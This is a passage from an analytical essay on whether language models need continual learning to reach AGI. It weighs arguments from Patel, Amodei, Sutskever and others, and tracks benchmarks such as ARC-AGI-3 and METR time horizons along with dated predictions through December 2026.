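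The models could also train on the same words repeatedly. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the standard categories now allow ten passes through the text and set no limit on computation. The results are therefore consistent with the idea that developers can trade computation for data. They also suggest that part of the 150,000-fold gap exists because developers with plenty of text have had little reason to use less of it.

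Making training more like how children learn has helped less than one might expect. Many teams in the first BabyLM Challenge ordered their training data from easy to hard, mostly without success. In the second, a year later, some teams trained models on images as well as text. In *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, Mueller, Ross and colleagues (2024) reported significant room for innovation, especially in combining images and text.

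### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, comes closer to measuring the ability Sutskever had in mind. It puts players into a series of unfamiliar games without instructions, so they have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. The score depends on how far a player gets and how many actions it takes compared with people, so a model that wins only after long trial and error scores low.

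In the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best score by a leading model was 0.50%. By September, OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached 62.7%, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). That score was on the standard harness, the software that connects every company's models to the games. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on another harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the context window. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models.

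In March these scores strongly supported the claim that models are poor at learning anything unfamiliar, but by September they supported it much less, at least for small, self-contained worlds. The difference between the two harnesses also suggests that much of the remaining trouble came from how the system kept track of earlier moves, which supports Lambert's view that researchers should judge the whole system and not just the model.

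However, the score counts only what a model does during a game, not the training that prepared it to play, which is where Patel finds the millionfold inefficiency. A developer could raise the score by training on thousands of similar games, as Sutskever's first student would, or by finding a better way for the model to learn, and no one could tell which from the score alone. It would be more informative to measure how much additional training a model needed for a new kind of work, and how much that training helped with the next kind.

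## December 2025: Patel's second essay, and whether earlier missing ingredients yielded to scaling

On 2 December 2025, a week after the Sutskever interview, Patel published a second essay on learning. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, said he was confused by people who expect AGI soon and also have high hopes for reinforcement learning. A whole supply chain of companies now builds practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. People don't rehearse every program they might ever need. Patel therefore saw two possibilities:

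- Models will soon learn on the job by themselves, which makes this training pointless.
- They won't, which means AGI is not close.

Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who notes that developers spend billions of dollars on experts who write questions and example answers. Patel took this spending as a sign that the companies themselves expect models to keep learning poorly at work. In the written version, which quotes him at greater length, Millidge compares the practice to the expert systems era, when specialists helped program their reasoning directly into computers. Millidge adds that it made him expect AGI slightly later.

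Patel sees the same problem in robotics. A person can learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little practice, so Patel thinks the hardware is good enough. Because no model learns that quickly, companies have to collect data on washing dishes and folding laundry in a thousand homes.

The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because training can pay for itself before it becomes unnecessary. Suppose a company spends $1 million teaching a model to use accounting software and earns $3 million from it over 18 months. That is a good investment even if models can learn such software by themselves after that. The spending is evidence that companies expect to need this training for another year or two, but it is weak evidence of whether they expect to need it in five years.

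### The macrophage on the slide

Patel described a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist expected it to be a long time before AI could do her job. Part of her recent work was deciding whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell, or just looked like them. The AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that training a model for this task would be easy.

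Patel didn't dispute that. He argued that it wouldn't be worthwhile to build a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for its next small task. He thinks people do a hundred things a day that depend on judgement and on what they have learned at work, and that these things change from day to day. Employers value human workers because they pick all this up without special training.

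The argument depends on how much work it takes to build a pipeline. If a coding agent could build the classifier in an afternoon from slides the biologist had already labelled, it might be worth having even for one laboratory. A model that accepts images might need only a few labelled slides in its context window. Either way, somebody still has to notice that the task exists, collect the examples and check the result, and then do the same for each of the other tasks.

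Patel considered the reply that teaching a skill once, before release, is far more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. He agreed for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but thought people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company, and that nobody can teach that part in advance.

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Zvi added that if developers replace their models every two months, each replacement loses what the old model learned on the job. This is a serious problem for learning stored in weights, because a LoRA adapter fits only the model it was trained with, but a new model can read its predecessor's notes. Zvi thought that Claude Opus 4.6 could learn to do most of a video editor's tasks within six months if it kept copious notes and got as much human attention as a new editor, although its owner would be using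 a later version by then.

### Could varied practice teach a model to learn?

Amodei expects varied practice environments to make models generalize, much as varied text did in pretraining. He told Patel in February 2026 that Anthropic already saw substantial generalization from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, but he gave no figures. He also thought a model could learn to control robots by training on many video games and simulations, even if it didn't learn the way people do.

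If he is right, the training that Patel considers a sign of failure could be how models acquire the ability to learn. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a pretrained model on a hundred kinds of software and another on a thousand, then giving both a program that neither had seen. If the second copy needed fewer attempts to master it, and the advantage kept growing with more variety, Patel's dilemma would be much weaker. If the second copy were better only at the programs it had practised, the dilemma would remain.

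### Automated researchers who can't learn

Another reply is that developers can use current methods to build an automated AI researcher, then run a million copies of it to solve continual learning. Kokotajlo's forecast relies on a similar sequence.

Patel compared this to the joke about a shop that loses money on every sale but makes it up in volume. People have been looking for the algorithm behind AGI for most of a century, and he found it "super implausible" that systems without a child's basic ability to learn would discover it. He added that a model doesn't need to make PowerPoint slides to do AI research, so companies that expected to automate research soon would have little reason to teach models that skill.

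The remark about PowerPoint has the same weakness as the dilemma, since companies also need products to sell. His main objection is better but leaves out a step. Engineers who can't fly have designed aeroplanes, so a researcher doesn't need an ability in order to build a machine that has it. The objection depends on whether the research itself requires that ability. A model could probably test a thousand small changes to a known method without remembering much from one test to the next, but finding a new principle may depend on learning from months of failed experiments.

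### The barriers that fell

Amodei is optimistic because earlier obstacles were overcome. In late 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he listed objections he had heard over the years. Critics said that networks could learn syntax but not meaning, then that they could write a sensible sentence but not a sensible paragraph, and most recently that they couldn't reason or that data would run out. Each time, he said, either developers found a way around the problem or scaling itself solved it. In an interview with a16z's *Improving AI*, he recalled his surprise when GPT-3 wrote simple Python programs, because most people thought such models couldn't reason at all.

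He told Patel that supposed barriers have a history of "dissolving within the big blob of compute" and that continual learning might not be a barrier. He also admitted that some barriers, such as the need for data, are real, and that continual learning might be another. He told Fridman that he had "nothing but inductive inference" to go on, and told the Big Technology Podcast (2025) that there was a 20 to 25% chance that models would stop improving within two years.

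Patel drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. Models had passed one test after another and still couldn't do most jobs, so he thought that once continual learning was solved, people might discover that something else was missing.

Amodei gave few dates or tests, which makes his examples hard to check. Five better-documented claims are easier to judge:

- In 2012, Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as a test of common sense. One question says that a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and asks what is too big.
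- In 2018, Gary Marcus wrote in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* that networks need huge numbers of examples and have no way to learn a concept from a verbal definition.
- In 2019, François Chollet published the first ARC puzzles to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills.
- In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MATH, a set of competition problems. They calculated that on current trends a model would need about 10³⁵ weights to solve 40% of them.
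- In 2022, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan* that models failed at simple planning, such as working out how to restack a set of blocks.

| Missing ability | Who said so | Test | What later passed it | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | Levesque and colleagues, 2012 | Winograd Schema Challenge | A fine-tuned RoBERTa, 2019 (90%) | Pretraining, then fine-tuning on about 40,000 similar questions |
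| Learning from a few examples or a definition | Marcus, 2018 | Using an invented word after reading its definition | GPT-3, 2020 | Almost entirely scale |
| Acquiring unfamiliar skills | Chollet, 2019 | ARC-AGI-1 | A preview of o3, 2024 (88%) | Reinforcement learning and heavy computation on each puzzle |
| Multi-step reasoning | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | MATH | Minerva, 2022 (50%); o1, 2024 (95%) | Scale, more mathematical text and voting among many answers; then reinforcement learning |
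| Planning | Valmeekam and colleagues, 2022 | Restacking blocks | o1-preview, 2024 (98%) | Reinforcement learning |

### What scale did by itself

Only one of the five barriers yielded almost entirely to scaling. GPT-3, which had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but more than a hundred times as many weights, could use an invented word correctly after reading its definition.

In other cases, such as the ARC puzzles, scale helped little. Scores rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024, although the models had grown enormously. Ryan Greenblatt then got about 50% on a public set of the puzzles, using scaffolding that had GPT-4o write thousands of candidate programs for each one. OpenAI's o3 scored much higher after reinforcement learning, though OpenAI had also trained it on many of the public practice puzzles.

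Hendrycks and colleagues had written that progress on MATH would probably require new algorithms. The sceptics were right about that, but they overestimated how hard those algorithms would be to find. A year later, Google's Minerva passed the paper's 40% mark with 540 billion weights, a tiny fraction of the number Hendrycks and colleagues had calculated would be needed.

Amodei can still count these cases as successes for scaling, because he uses the word broadly. His 2017 "big blob of compute" hypothesis lists seven things that matter, including the amount of computation, the breadth of the data and an objective that keeps working at larger scale. Reinforcement learning provides one such objective, and he told the Big Technology Podcast that the supposed obstacle to reasoning "turned out just to be RL". The record supports him in this broad sense, but it gives little support to the idea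 that the same training on more computers will be enough.

Continual learning also differs from reasoning in the feedback available for training. Reinforcement learning improved reasoning because developers had many problems with answers that a program could check, and such feedback is scarce at work.

### Choosing which barriers to count

A list of barriers that fell will always make the next one look weak. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way of estimating a chance from a record, gives

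chance of another success = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, five successes in five cases give the next case a 6/7, or 86%, chance of success. If the list also included five barriers that scaling had not overcome, the chance would be 6/12, or 50%. The rule assumes that the cases are alike, which these are not.

A fairer test is a list that someone wrote before knowing the results. Marcus named ten problems with deep learning in 2018, and language models have since made great progress on some, such as drawing conclusions that a text doesn't state. But his complaint that people can't fully trust deep learning's answers still applies, and so does his complaint that it presumes a largely stable world, which is close to Patel's complaint about continual learning.

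*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* gives a more recent list: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. It claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. That claim is too strong, since GPT-3 needed far fewer examples of a new task than earlier systems did, but all six problems remain unsolved.

Passing a test doesn't always show the ability either. When researchers built WinoGrande, a larger set of Winograd questions with many of the statistical clues removed, the best model scored 79% and people scored 94%. GPT-4 later reached 87.5%, closing much of the gap. In the block puzzles, o1-preview's score fell from 98% to 53% when researchers replaced the action names with unrelated words, although the solutions were the same. GPT-3 succeeded with invented words but doesn't retain them after the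 session ends, a limit directly relevant to the continual learning debate.

The five barriers took between two and seven years to overcome. If continual learning takes as long, counting from Patel's first essay, it would be solved between 2027 and 2032, which is consistent with both his view and Amodei's. But McCloskey and Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, and counting from then, this barrier has already lasted five times as long as the longest-lasting of the others.

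### Moving the goalposts

AI optimists often complain that sceptics change their definition of AGI whenever a model meets the old one. Patel admits that this complaint is often fair, but defends some of the changes. If someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. It couldn't, so he concluded that he had misunderstood what such work requires. He now defines AGI as something like a system that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

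Patel predicts that by 2030 companies will have made significant progress on continual learning and will earn hundreds of billions of dollars. He expects that he will again be saying AGI needs several more things.

Patel's evidence that today's models fall short is mostly economic. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he estimated that AI companies' revenue was about ten thousand times lower. He rejected the explanation that firms are slow to adopt new technology, arguing that companies hire people all the time, and that an AI could read all of a firm's messages in minutes and wouldn't carry the risk of a bad hire.

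Zvi said he had hardly ever disagreed with Patel more. An AI may cost little to install, but most people don't know what it can do or how to set it up. He thought that even if developers never released another model, firms would automate most of today's white-collar computer tasks given ten years to adapt to the existing ones. Amodei gave Patel clearer evidence when he said that large companies adopt Claude Code many months later than start-ups do. Both can buy the same product, so a difference in capability can't be the reason.

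But a delay of months doesn't explain a thousands-fold gap. Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, and at that rate a year's delay would account for only a tenfold gap. He also agreed with Patel that current models are not AGI. Patel also attributed the gap to the disproportionate share of value that the best people produce in knowledge work. Comparing a model with an average worker therefore overstates the model's value, which could rise very quickly once it matches the best workers.

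The best answer to Patel's defence is that he was right to change his mind, but if he would have named the wrong bottleneck in 2020, he may also have named the wrong one in June 2025. His own forecast for 2030 allows for that. His past mistakes also don't show that the remaining pieces will take long to find, since earlier pieces often took only a few years. Zvi made the related point that people now treat ten years until human-level AI as a long time.

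### Does a new paradigm mean a long wait?

In his 2026 essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that AGI need not be far away even if it requires a new paradigm. Many sceptics argue that language models can't become AGI, so a new paradigm is needed and AGI must be far away. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010 and the transformer to 2017, and asks how long another advance of each size might take.

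He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. In its usual mathematical form, if a years have passed since the last such advance, the chance of waiting more than another t years is

a / (a + t)

For an advance as big as the transformer, a is 9. The chance of waiting more than three years is therefore 9/12, or 75%, and the chance that it comes within three years is 25%. Alexander gives the 25% and 50% figures below, and the rest come from the formula.

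| Size of advance | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

The first column supports his conclusion that needing a new paradigm is no reason to dismiss AGI in the next few years. The last column supports it less, because the same rule leaves a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for something as big as the transformer. Alexander calls the rule a useful upper bound because the number of AI researchers is growing fast and AI may soon help them. But a rule based on one interval gives little information about either end of the range, and the wait will be longer if AGI needs two or three new ideas in succession.

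A commenter on Byrnes's essay *Foom and Doom 1* took the opposite view. The commenter saw no compelling reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years, because neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one.

Alexander also argues that a new paradigm would catch up quickly. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time building up scale, which they now have. While language models keep improving, companies have little reason to risk another approach. If progress stopped, he expects they would spend a few confused months trying the proposals they already had, and then scaling would continue from where it left off.

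That depends on having a proposal that works at scale. Hope and the other designs from late 2025 are candidates, but their published tests used models of at most a few billion weights. Javed expects the algorithms he and Sutton are developing to give worse results before better ones, which doesn't fit a pause of a few months.

Patel doubted that continual learning would be solved in one decisive moment. He compared it to in-context learning, which GPT-3 made famous in 2020 and developers were still improving. He expected some company to release a feature called continual learning in 2026, and human-level learning to take another five to ten years. He thought rivals would soon copy the first version, so he no longer expected its inventor to pull far ahead. He also expected diminishing returns from pooling experience. The first thousand copies of an AI consultant would learn a great deal from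 their work, but the millionth would rarely see anything important that the others had missed.

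## How the 2025 predictions stood by December 2026

Three of the debate's dated predictions were for 2026, and the others are for 2028 or later. Douglas had forecast that developers would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" that year, and they very probably didn't. Patel had expected AI companies to release something they called continual learning, and at least one small company came close. Douglas had been confident that AI would handle expense reports and similar paperwork by the end of 2026, but there is little evidence of whether it did.

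| Who and when | Prediction | What would settle it | State by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas, May 2025 | AI handles expense reports and similar paperwork by the end of 2026 | Agents that complete such paperwork unaided | Unclear |
| Douglas, by January 2026 | Developers solve continual learning satisfactorily in 2026 | A general-purpose model that keeps skills it learns from ordinary use | Very probably missed |
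| Patel, December 2025 | AI companies probably release something called continual learning in 2026 | A launch under that name by a leading company | A small company came close |
| Patel, December 2025 | Human-level continual learning may take another 5 to 10 years | A model that learns a job as a person does | Open, but his later forecast implies an earlier date |
| Patel, June 2025 | Even chance by 2028 that AI does a small firm's taxes from start to finish | A correct return, including the search for receipts and missing invoices | Open |
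| Patel, June 2025 | Even chance by 2032 that AI learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | For example, an AI video editor as good as a human after six months | Open |
| Kokotajlo, June 2025 | Even chance of human-like learning on the job by the end of 2028 | The same test | Open |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | About ten years until agents can work like an employee or intern | A company gives an agent an intern's job | Open |
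| Sutskever, November 2025 | A system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years | Equally fast learning across unfamiliar jobs | Open until 2045 |

The best evidence on paperwork comes from an advertisement in Patel's June 2026 essay, where he says that the finance company Mercury drafts a payment whenever a contractor emails him an invoice. He still reviews each payment. Doing his taxes would also require noticing which invoices never arrived.

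### Douglas's forecast for 2026

gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026) traces Douglas's forecast to the No Priors podcast. It also quotes someone who called the forecast the most consequential statement from inside an AI company since Amodei's claims about AGI timelines.

Whether the forecast failed depends on what "satisfying" means. If it means that a model can learn a job from the person it works for, both sides of the debate agree that current models fall short. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said on 24 November that they lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He has argued this since 2025, so he has an interest in defending it. But Kokotajlo, who has consistently expected faster progress, made a similar point three days later in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation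 published by Patel (2026), where he named data inefficiency as a limitation that current systems still have.

A looser standard would count a system that remembers through written notes. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, an essay from the summer of 2026, describes continual learning as so far "entirely explicit", with everything kept in text files outside the model. It also criticizes Claude's memory for often bringing up irrelevant facts, for example by relating a question about fruit flies to the user's job search. Lambert had expected stronger models to make ChatGPT's memory seem magical by about the start of 2027. One user's complaint about a rival product suggests that written memory was not yet satisfying either, though it doesn't refute his prediction.

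Douglas made a second forecast at the same time, that robotics would start working "much, much faster than people expect", according to Transformer. In the November conversation, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also predicted fast progress. He expected robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed by the next year.

### What companies called continual learning

Datawizz, a start-up that sells software for training specialized models, announced a product called Continuous Learning on 29 January (Datawizz 2026). The software collects prompts, outputs and user reactions from a customer's model and turns them into fine-tuning data. If a support worker edits a suggested reply, for example, the software trains the model to prefer the new wording, and it counts a reopened support ticket as a bad outcome. It tests each updated model on recent requests before release.

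The weights change only when the customer's settings trigger an update. Datawizz says "continuous" is "configurable, not always-on". Its announcement gives no figures for how much a model improves or forgets.

In February Baseten (2026), which hosts AI models for other companies, called continual learning for specialized tasks "essentially solved". It meant tasks with a fixed prompt and a well-defined output, such as summarizing documents or extracting data from them. Baseten argues that remembering gets harder as the range of things to remember grows, so the problem is manageable when a model has only one task. Producing Patel's transcripts would probably qualify. But his editors also worked out for themselves what the audience liked, a task nobody had defined in advance.

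Cursor's Composer, described earlier, is the only one of these with published measurements, which show small gains from updating the weights about every five hours. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Khurram Javed accepted Composer and Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, as examples of continual learning, but objected that they learn from everyone at once. He wanted to teach his own copy something specific and not "fight with 100,000 other people" over what the shared model should learn.

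Javed said that Cursor pools data from its users to limit forgetting. This isn't possible in most jobs, which provide only a single stream of experience.

The computation required is another obstacle to personal copies. In August 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* estimated that one set of weights for DeepSeek V3, a large open model, runs efficiently only when answering more than 2,400 requests at once. A large company might generate that much traffic for its own version. A single user with a full set of personal weights could need over a hundred times as much computation for each answer. Small adapters would avoid most of this extra computation.

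The leading developers kept releasing new versions of their models. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight releases between 9 and 18 November from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, came out on 9 November with knowledge up to June. It can use information about later events, or anything a user taught the previous version, only if that information is in its context window, which holds one million tokens.

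Patel also mentioned an unreleased "dreaming" feature in leaked source code for Anthropic's programming agent. He guessed that it would mainly write notes for itself, which would make it another form of written memory.

### Much longer tasks without continual learning

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered recent models' results by up to 20%, so the January and May figures aren't strictly comparable.

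Going from one hour to 16 takes four doublings, and only about 13 months passed between the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and METR's test of Mythos Preview. Even people who followed these measurements closely underestimated the growth. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog of AI forecasts, predicted the time horizon for all of 2026 in mid-January and found the number clearly too low by early March.

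The progress from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview is strong evidence that models can do much longer tasks without learning after deployment. It does not show that any model learned after deployment, because Anthropic trained and released new models rather than having Claude 3.7 Sonnet learn from its work for people.

In his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel attributes most such gains to more and better data. He doubts that models have become much more sample efficient in training over the last few years. He says that at least several hundred experts write examples and scoring guides for each skill, and that companies advertise for work as specific as turning old documents into polished Word files. He also cites Epoch AI's finding that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. He takes the short delay as a sign that data drives progress,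 because rivals can copy data from a model's public answers but can't copy its developer's training methods that way. This inference is weaker, since rivals can also catch up by hiring researchers or reading published work.

Having a long time horizon is also different from being able to learn a job. METR measures how much a model can do in one attempt, while Patel's complaint is that models don't improve from one attempt to the next. Suppose two assistants each edit half of their podcast episodes well in January, and an episode takes a person eight hours. A test that month would give both assistants an eight-hour horizon, even if by June the first still edits half of them well and the second edits nine out of ten well.

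The two might converge if horizons became long enough. Six months of full-time work is about 1,040 hours, which is 65 times as long as 16 hours, or about six more doublings. In METR's January table, the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days, and at that rate the horizon would reach six months around September 2027. A model that could handle a six-month project in one attempt would have to use in the sixth month what it learned in the first, whether through notes, its context window or something else. Such a model would support Amodei's view that learning after deployment may be unnecessary. But nobody has shown that the trend continues that far, and the model would still need a way to carry its experience into the next project.

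### Faster AI research, and what still needs people

After three months inside Anthropic, METR reported in November 2026 that the company was making progress on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that most of the speed-up probably came from its extensive use of AI (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Patel also cites the companies' own figures. The tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used coding agents most went from about $1,000 worth a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

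METR's finding is the most useful of these, because it comes from outside the company and estimates the effect on progress. OpenAI's figure measures how much its researchers used the agents but not what they achieved. Anthropic used its own models to rate which work Claude was leading. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes how the report on Anthropic led some people working on AI safety to give up hope that policy could prevent a disaster.

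The agents still needed help with long research tasks. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that people had to intervene in more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. Pathways AI found in summer 2026 that models had worse judgement than an intern in many areas, even within software engineering. METR's conclusion covers only well-scoped tasks, where someone has already decided what to do and how to recognize success. An employee's experience often matters most in those decisions.

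### Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030

In December 2025, Patel expected AGI in "the next decade or two" and doubted that automated researchers would find the missing algorithm. Earlier in 2026 he would still have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By November 2026 he thought AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, possibly months. He expected AI to match the best human experts in every field soon afterwards, by 2030 and plausibly in 2027.

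Patel still doesn't think models can learn on the job. On 24 November he said that they are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". But he has changed his mind about the order in which abilities will arrive. He now thinks developers can automate AI research first and get human-like learning from the result, which is close to what Kokotajlo and Greenblatt told him in June 2025.

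Progress in mathematics persuaded Patel. In 2024 models could barely solve any problems in a high-school competition, and by the autumn of 2026 OpenAI claimed that a model had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks these successes come from great persistence and from connecting ideas in neighbouring fields, and that the same strengths are useful in AI research. He gives the example of the transformer, since many researchers before 2017 had noticed that attention was useful. Douglas has half-written a blog post on how someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

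Toby Ord objects that proof is only part of mathematics. He sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or find new fields. Patel replies that the systems solved their problems without those abilities. He adds that mathematicians want theorems mainly for the understanding they bring, while an AI company only needs a new method to work.

The comparison has a weakness, because a computer can check a formal proof quickly, while a new training method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and finding out takes time and a lot of computation. Cindy Wu raised a related problem in a comment. She thought Patel had skipped over how much of AI research consists of turning a vague aim into a measurement that a model can't game. He replied with several suggestions, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't trained on, how fast it masters an unfamiliar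 video game, and whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. These would be good tests of progress but slow to repeat thousands of times, particularly the last one, which requires training a new model.

Wu also asked where the data would come from. Patel and the Princeton student Jerry Han had compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, using at least tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computation. They found that better data explained more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially, which AI researchers can do without expertise in other fields. This answers Wu's question for pretraining, but not for the later training in particular skills, for which Patel had written in June that developers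 need hundreds of experts at a time.

If his new forecast is right and AI equals the best human experts in every field by 2030, it will presumably learn white-collar jobs before 2032, and the "5 to 10 years" he gave in December 2025 will prove too long.

In August 2026 Patel also reversed his December 2025 prediction that competitors would quickly catch up with the first version of continual learning. The Dwarkesh Podcast essay predicts that the best model will attract the most work, learn the most from it and improve faster than its rivals. Customers would also find it expensive to leave, because a replacement would lack months of experience with their organization. Companies might then release their best models sooner. Anthropic used Mythos internally for four months before releasing it publicly in June, and under continual learning that delay would have meant four months less experience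 with customers.

### Kokotajlo, Sutton and the others

Kokotajlo's timeline has moved a little earlier. In June 2025 he expected AI to program better than the best human engineers in early 2028. In the November 2026 conversation, he thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. He still expects automation to come first, and the faster research that follows to make data inefficiency "melt away relatively quickly" and produce AI that learns flexibly from all kinds of experience.

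Kokotajlo's forecast depends on better algorithms making up for a fixed supply of computation and real-world data. Erdil doubts that research can speed up as much as that requires. He gave a 10 to 20% chance of extreme superintelligence within three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

Sutton's view has hardly changed. He told Sequoia Capital that it is strange to expect PhD-level expertise from something whose "weights never change". He called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough in the use of language, but estimated that language is only 20 or 25% of intelligence. He hoped that Oak Lab would produce a far better form of continual deep learning within a couple of years.

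The interviewers suggested that shared weights could hold common skills while the context window held personal details. Javed agreed that context could hold some of what a model learns, but said the weights must change too. He gave the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and at first can't walk, but can learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet. The example shows how thoroughly a brain can replace an old skill, but an assistant may not need to change nearly as much to remember a client's preferences.

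Models have become much better at operating a computer, one of the weaknesses Karpathy named in October 2025. TecAdmin reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of this skill, though the figure is Anthropic's own. According to Wiblin, Karpathy had changed his mind in favor of coding agents by the end of 2025, but an agent that could do an intern's job would still need a way to learn from being told something once.

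Amodei's prediction became more specific but not much more certain. In February 2026, he gave roughly even odds that AI would match Patel's video editor some time between 2027 and 2029.

Erdil made a prediction for 2027 that could test learning more directly. He expects that AI will by then be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online game shop. If a model could do this with newly released games that its developer hadn't used for training, and needed no more practice than a person, that would count against Sutskever's claim that models generalize much worse than people.
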